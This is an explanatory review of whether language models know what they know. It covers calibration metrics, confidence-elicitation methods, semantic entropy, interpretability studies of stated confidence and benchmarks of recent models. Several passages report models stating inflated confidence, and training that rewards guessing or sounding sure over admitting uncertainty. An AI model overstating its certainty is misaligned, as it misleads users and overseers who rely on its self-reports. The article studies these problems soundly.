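# Do language models know what they know? Calibration, reported confidence and confabulation

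## What calibration measures and what confabulation means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. When a user asks how sure it is of an answer, it will usually give a figure, say 80%. Such figures can be checked against results by asking the model enough questions whose answers are known, but this doesn't show where the figures come from. The model may be drawing on information about its own state, in which case it knows something about what it knows. Or it may be producing a plausible number of the sort people write after an answer, learned from text like the rest of its output. Researchers disagree about this, partly because the words "calibration" and "confabulation" are used loosely.

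### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is a separate property. A model discriminates if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, even if those confidence levels don't match how often it is right. Psychologists study both properties in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

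The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts *N* answers into groups, or bins, by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

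$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

The standard measure of discrimination alone is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and confidence that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones scores 1.

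Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. All 2,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 40% in every wrong one. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.4 in the lower, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.07, and its AUROC is 1.

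Model A reports the same confidence for every answer, and that number matches its overall accuracy. It is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B is badly calibrated because it reports 90% whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong, yet those numbers separate its right and wrong answers perfectly. B's problem is easier to fix, since a user who has seen its record can read 90% as "right" and 40% as "wrong". Relabelling can't separate A's answers because they all have the same number.

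The Brier score registers both faults. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model gives it confidence *c*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The second term is the penalty for bad calibration. It is zero when *c* equals *p*, so the best number to give is the true one. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term is what remains when answers that share a number are a mixture of right and wrong. A's 0.24 comes entirely from the first term and B's 0.07 entirely from the second. Comparing Brier scores across tasks can mislead, because a model that is nearly always wrong can get a low score just by giving low figures throughout, with no skill at picking out its rare successes.

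ECE has its own weakness, since its value depends on how the answers are binned. If all of Model B's answers go into a single bin, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE drops from 0.22 to 0.10. This happens because underconfidence on the right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 commercial models, ranks the models by Brier score.

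Something close to Model A occurs in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few common values until the average matched its accuracy, and it was no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge by itself, because a model can achieve it by matching its confidence to the average difficulty of the questions.

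### Where a confidence figure comes from

The numbers that go into these formulas have several sources, and in most of them the model does not state anything.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. An experimenter with access to the output layer can read the probability the model gave to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, they can see how the model divided probability among options A to D. This token probability can understate the model's confidence in a free-form answer, because the model may split probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

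P(True) avoids the problem of wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, put the question and answer back into the prompt, asked whether the proposed answer was true or false, and recorded the probability on "True". The method is a hybrid, because the model's one-word reply to a question in plain words would be a report, but the experimenter reads the probability from the output layer.

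P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is estimated from the question alone, without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". P(IK) in this form is therefore the output of a purpose-built predictor, although its name sounds like a first-person report. The researchers also considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but did not pursue this when early experiments showed no major gains.

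Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states in its reply. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words (2022)* gives "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. It is the easiest kind to collect, since it takes one reply and no access to the model's internals, and it is the kind that ordinary users see. It is also the kind most open to the suspicion that it reflects something other than the model's own uncertainty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for a probability on a scale where 25 stood for a blind guess among four options. Some questions concerned facts that no model could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these questions the stronger models gave 25, although they guessed right far more than a quarter of the time. Their answer matched the scale's definition of a blind guess better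 than it matched their accuracy, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt.

Output consistency is how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the experimenter can score that answer 0.7. The score comes from the model's behaviour, not its internals, and is coarse because ten samples allow only a handful of distinct scores.

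Steyvers and Peters compare readings of a model's token probabilities with work on animals. Rats wait longer for a food reward after a choice they are more confident about, so researchers can use the waiting time to measure confidence without a verbal report. Similarly, if token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, the system contains some information about correctness. The model's words may not draw on that information, and Steyvers and Peters note that token-based measures tend to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

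### Three senses of confabulation

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with memory loss after damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry knows that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is false. He is sincere, and fills the gap in his memory with whatever is plausible given the rest of what he knows. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* adds that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. Some patients act on their stories, for example by setting off by train to a job they held when they were young.

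Older clinical definitions required a confabulation to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues against this requirement, since the same process can produce a false memory on one occasion and a true one on another. Bortolotti agrees that a confabulation can be true, because a person without access to the relevant evidence may still be right by accident. On this view, a claim is a confabulation if it is ill-grounded and the speaker does not notice. The definition matters for language models because a good record of accuracy counts directly against the charge of confabulation only if confabulations must be false.

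Writing about AI uses both "confabulation" and "hallucination", and many papers treat them as interchangeable. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report that some people prefer "confabulation" because "hallucination" suggests a faulty perception, and language models may not perceive anything. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations more narrowly as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's output. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes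 consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

This definition has the merit that one can test for it. The method, semantic entropy, is a refined form of output consistency. The experimenter samples several answers (ten in the main experiments) and groups those that mean the same thing, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of probability in group *k*, the entropy is

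$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between G12C and G12D gives about 0.69, and more scattered answers give higher values. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, reached 0.687. The models were small by present standards, and P(True) appeared to improve with size, so the ranking may not hold for current systems. The definition is very different from Henry's case. It doesn't include sincerity, a feeling of being right or a failure to notice a gap, and a researcher can apply it without asking the model anything about itself.

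The remaining sense concerns explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then named a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%, but the students explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

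Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, using theories shared across their culture, rather than by introspection. If so, their reports will be correct when the plausible cause is the real one, and an outsider should do equally well. An experiment with a fictitious job applicant supported this. Subjects read the applicant's file and said how much each of five facts had affected their judgments of her, while observers who had seen only a one-line description of each fact guessed at the effects. For judgments of intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much subjects liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly. Because even an almost perfectly accurate report can be made without introspection,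 the way to test for introspection is to compare the speaker with a well-informed outsider.

People can also do well on that test. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between homes to rent or films to watch and then state how much weight they had given to each feature. In the two studies with homes, the stated weights correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that a statistical model recovered from the choices. In the study with films, the average correlation was 0.57. The choosers reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could estimate them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their stocking study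 still shows that people can sincerely and fluently invent a cause, but not that they always do. The study asked people why they made a choice, not how sure they were, so this sense of confabulation applies most directly to a model that explains why it is 80% sure.

The 80% can be interpreted in three ways. The first is that models have self-knowledge, so the figure can express information about what this particular model knows, as Kadavath and colleagues took their results to suggest. The second is that stated confidence is a learned way of talking, which would explain why it clusters on a few high values even when the answers are wrong, as Wang and colleagues found. The third is that the figure can be accurate because the model infers it from cues. People may do something similar, according to a theory of Koriat's that Steyvers and Peters describe, in which a person's certainty comes from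 how consistently the same answer comes to mind.

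## The case that models know what they know

To know what it knows, a model must contain information about whether its answer to a particular question is likely to be right, and that information must be able to affect what it reports. The case that models know what they know starts with Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 tested a family of models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Except in one quick test on a chat assistant, the models had been trained only to predict text.

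### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested models on multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models. Each prompt listed the options with letters and ended with "Answer:", and the researchers read the probability the model gave each letter. For the largest models, these probabilities came close to how often the answers were right. Calibration improved with size on almost every test, and improved again when the prompt included five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration showed no clear relation across the tasks, so easy questions alone don't explain the good calibration. But calibration was worse when a model had to write out the chosen option in full instead of giving its letter.

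A model can do well on multiple-choice questions just by comparing the options. Asked who the first US president was, it may put nearly all its probability on George Washington because the other options, Barack Obama and Michael Jackson, are much less plausible. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could judge an option on its own merits by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt didn't help.

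The models did much better when they judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false. On a mixture of correct and incorrect options, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. The models' difficulty with "none of the above" may therefore come from that option itself rather than from judging single answers.

### P(True): checking an answer

P(True) applies the same true-or-false question to the model's own answers. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, programming problems, school maths problems (GSM8K), and supplying the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

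Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging options from elsewhere, because it usually gave a fair amount of probability to the wrong answers it produced. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and was poorly calibrated, though the largest model's right answers still got noticeably higher values than its wrong ones. Adding twenty examples improved calibration a good deal but did little for AUROC. It seems that the model could already tell many right answers from wrong ones, and that the examples mainly taught it which probabilities to assign.

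Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped further. In the sample prompt, the model sees five answers to the question of who was the third US president (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington) and must judge whether Monroe is correct. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked maths solutions. Using both the 20 examples and the five answers gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models.

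These results show that a model can check an answer, which is not quite the same as self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) concerns a fact about the world, and that a language model has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text that someone else supplied. The five sampled answers in the prompt also show how consistent the model's outputs are, and any reader could use that information.

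### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(IK) is closer to a question about the model itself, because different models know different things and the model has no proposed answer to check. The researchers first fine-tuned the whole network, including the added output, on trivia questions alone and tested it on other tasks. They then trained on four tasks and repeated the tests. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

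| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the predictor learned from trivia carried over to arithmetic and programming, but on LAMBADA and GSM8K it did only slightly better than chance. Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities to nearly every item, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would have scored. Broader training helped even on GSM8K, which was in neither training set.

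The most suggestive result is that relevant information in the prompt raised P(IK) without further training. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Articles also raised P(IK) on average across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. Good hints for maths problems raised it too. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but by less than good hints, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

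The same rodeo question got two very different P(IK) values, so P(IK) can't simply be a score for how obscure a question sounds. It could still be an estimate of how hard the question is for any reader who has that article. Because of this possibility, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data.

Another doubt is whether fine-tuning the whole network revealed existing knowledge or created it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged. They recorded a model's hidden states after it had read a question but before it produced any text, and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from them whether its answer would be right. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other tests of knowledge, better than the models' own stated predictions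 did. So even without special training, these models contain information about whether they will answer correctly. That information is linked to at least some of what they say, since their "I don't know" replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

### Teaching a model to say it

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to report its uncertainty freely in words. P(True) and P(IK) are not reports of this kind.

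"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" uses arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in it differ from people's, so a model that copied how sure people sound about a sum would misjudge its own reliability. The paper's test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, divided further by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence figure equal to GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. In one case GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence figure was 19% because it usually failed at that kind of rounding.

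The researchers then tested the model on two unfamiliar sets. One had questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime number below some limit. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions, against 21% on the training questions. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of its answer, 0.337 for a trained version of P(True), and 0.341 for a constant guess taken from the training set. Its stated confidence was still too low overall, because the training questions had been harder.

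Results on the second set, multiplication and division, were less favourable. Stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess at 0.153, and both measures based on token probabilities did better. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the many-answer questions was 0.41, about the same as for a constant guess. Training GPT-3 to state its confidence in words thus gave it a skill that transferred to some new problems but not others.

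Lin, Hilton and Evans also tested simpler explanations. If GPT-3 had only learned to read out its token probabilities, its stated confidence should have succeeded and failed on the same tasks as those probabilities, but the match was only moderate. They also built a statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, that model did clearly worse than GPT-3, with a Brier score of 0.177 against 0.127 for a version of GPT-3 that used five confidence labels instead of percentages. On the many-answer set the two were nearly level, at 0.297 and 0.290, so the comparison rules out less there.

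Two further findings suggest that GPT-3 had relevant information before the training. First, putting 50 examples in the prompt, without changing the network, worked almost as well as the full training, and 50 examples are too few to cover so many kinds of problem. However, the researchers averaged over the five most likely confidence figures for this test, so it did not measure only what the model stated. Second, the version with five labels worked slightly better when the labels were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" than when they ran from "lowest" to "highest". This is evidence against the idea that GPT-3 was repeating expressions of confidence from human writing. But because each label recorded accuracy on a type of question, GPT-3 may have learned which sums it tends to get wrong, as an outsider could from its test results.

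### Two kinds of signal

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separated these possibilities. They trained ten open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5-9B, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were absent from training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the earlier confidence was a number the model wrote, while the later one came from an added output like the one for P(IK).

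The researchers then asked what the trained predictors were tracking. They defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the right option. They also measured output consistency, calculated here from the probabilities of the options instead of from repeated answers:

$$\mathrm{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are spread evenly and 1 when the model is certain of one option. A model that is firmly wrong has low accuracy but high consistency. For example, if it puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88.

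On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Predictors trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on questions about medicine or academic subjects. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

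Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as first-person metacognition, because it depends on how the model's own probabilities are spread. Tracking accuracy is closer to third-person metacognition, in which the model learns its record on familiar topics as an observer might. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. It also survived when they moved the added output to the middle of the network, so that output wasn't merely copying the final probabilities. Accuracy tracking largely disappeared after the same move.

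This supports a limited kind of self-knowledge. The models could learn to report how consistent their answers were, even on unfamiliar subjects, but this doesn't let them tell a firmly held false belief from a true one. Varied answers can mislead too. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote many different correct solutions to programming problems, so variation became a poorer sign of ignorance as models improved. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, where this problem can't arise.

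### How a stated figure arises inside the model

A trained predictor can show what information is available, but not whether a model uses it when a user asks how sure it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its choices were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

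The model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it might have done so already. Gemma's design makes it possible to tell which, because the hidden states at any token, across all 62 layers, can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The prompt had a line break between the answer and the request for confidence, so any information about confidence in the hidden states at that line break must have been there before the request.

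The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the hidden states while the model runs. The researchers took 25 correct answers with very high stated confidence and 25 with very low stated confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state of the low-confidence group from that of the high-confidence group. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 for steering at the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 for steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

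In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer with an uninformative average, and the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered none.

Both results could arise if the line break held a copy of the answer and the model judged that copy later. The swap experiment tested this by moving the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. Moving a state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. These shifts were much larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which controlled for the disturbance that any swap causes.

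The researchers also cut the last prompt token's links to the question and answer, which had no more effect than cutting a link to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, cutting that token's link to the line break changed about 21% of the replies, roughly twice as many as the control. Together the experiments indicate that Gemma evaluates an answer as the answer is completed, stores the result just after it, and retrieves the result when someone asks. The effects were partial, which suggests that other routes contribute. Patching and swapping gave similar results in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, the information was also spread through the written reasoning.

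The stored signal held information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't make up its stated confidence on the spot, but it doesn't show that the extra information is accurate. The average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so part of what the model adds may be bias.

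The added information is at least related to what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models the option to decline to answer. Stated confidence helped to predict when they declined, even after controlling for token probabilities, and steering Gemma towards high confidence made it decline less often. However, the steering pattern came partly from the probability Gemma gave to declining, so it may have directly encoded some of Gemma's preference about whether to decline.

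Some evidence also suggests that the stored signal concerns whether the answer is true. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to check its trivia answers and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (an AUROC of 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74), which shows that two of the model's own judgments agree. Predicting which wrong answers Gemma will replace with right ones is a harder test. Token probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of its verdict together did no better than chance, but a probe on the hidden states at the line break reached an AUROC of 0.61.

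## The case that stated confidence is learned talk

Sceptics point out that a model produces a stated confidence such as "90%" in the same way as the rest of its reply, by choosing likely text. It learned which figures are likely from human writing and from later training that rewarded some replies over others. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, call stated confidence "more text" and argue that training teaches a model how people talk about being sure, but not how often those people are right. All three have ties to the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes another kind of model for quantitative work, but researchers without that interest have raised the same suspicion.

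Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely". On their account, a model ranks possible continuations by how likely they are, and nothing inside it separates true continuations from false ones. They therefore hold that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect any internal signal of uncertainty. Their argument is conceptual, and it conflicts with the experiments in which probes predicted a model's success from its hidden states. Those experiments are still consistent with a weaker claim, that models contain information about whether they will succeed but their stated confidence depends more on habits of speech than on that information.

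### What training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues' quick test on a chat assistant gave an early sign of what later training does. Their assistant had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Its token probabilities looked badly calibrated until the researchers set the temperature to 2.5. Temperature, *T*, is a setting that spreads out or sharpens a model's probabilities:

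$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 2.5, a 99-to-1 split between two options becomes about 86 to 14. Since using this one temperature for all questions fixed most of the problem, RLHF had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information in it.

Users of commercial chatbots often can't see token probabilities, so researchers began asking the models how confident they were. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of chat models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues then found that it was still too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty, according to the review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that most of the figures Xiong and colleagues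 collected were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight chat models with their base versions, which had only been trained to predict text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base versions' token probabilities had an average expected calibration error of 0.06. The chat versions averaged 0.19, which rose to 0.22 when the prompts also used the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

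When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the average ECE was 0.39 for the text-predicting versions and 0.61 for the chat versions in the chat format. Because the models had to rate all four options one at a time, these ECE values largely reflect how readily they endorse wrong answers and don't bear directly on Tian and colleagues' comparison. The results do suggest that chat training isn't the only source of inflated percentages, because models trained only to predict text also gave them.

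Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore pays however small *p* is, and *Hearsay or Fact?* summarises the lesson as a reward for guessing over expressing uncertainty. A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, the average score from guessing would be

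$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so the chance of being right must be above 75%.

The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they claim to be 95% sure instead of 60%, since a test that checks only the answer doesn't score the stated confidence. Leng and colleagues identified a more direct cause in 2025, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite. The reward models used in RLHF often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct, so training on those scores teaches a model to sound sure.

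### How far off recent models are

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that no model could know. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103, while five models scored worse than the random guesser would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all the confidence levels it stated were near 25% or above 80%.

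The best scores show more than a fixed habit of sounding sure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. However, a model could beat that score by recognising the unknowable questions as a type and giving them 25%, as an outsider could. The test is small, and its only human participant scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question, which is weak evidence of how people in general would score.

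*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested six newer models on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, running each question three times. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated every answer at 90% confidence or more, with an average of 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of figures. The answers it rated at 90% or more had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Adding irrelevant documents changed the corresponding figures to 98.4% and 81.4% for GPT-5.6-sol, and 93.5% and 88.9% for Fable 5. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller.

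Models can be much further off when they predict success on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems, the model attempted the remaining 87. It had given itself an average chance of 61.7%, but it settled 9 (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. The model was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to settle them. It settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many that are harder than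 they look.

The same error appears on more routine work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before starting. All were overconfident, from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two test sets to 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. They lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

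Some models are underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test in which models named the author of a text and said how sure they were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average and right 5% of the time, whereas the Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, tended to be underconfident. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. These models presumably learned from much the same kinds of human writing, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain why some are overconfident and others underconfident. Differences in later training are a more likely cause.

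A misleading task can also make confidence a poor guide to correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to work out a writer's age, and the style of one item pointed to the wrong person. The models that most often chose that person were 73% to 88% confident. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. This was a single narrow task, but it shows that a model can be as confident when it relies on a bad cue as when it relies on a good one.

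### Comparisons with people

People are often overconfident too, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model lacks self-knowledge. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots released between 2023 and early 2025. The tasks were predicting football results and Oscar winners, recognising sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions. The chatbots estimated their total scores more accurately than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurately in 7. They also did at least as well as people in 24 of 28 comparisons of AUROC, which measures how reliably right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

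Chatbots were worse than people at learning from doing a task. In the sketch game, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted on average that it would recognise 10 of 20 drawings. It recognised fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. People's estimates moved closer to their true scores after the task. Claude Haiku 3.5, however, also gave better estimates afterwards in both studies that included it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident in the first trivia study, expecting 14 right answers out of 22 and getting 16.

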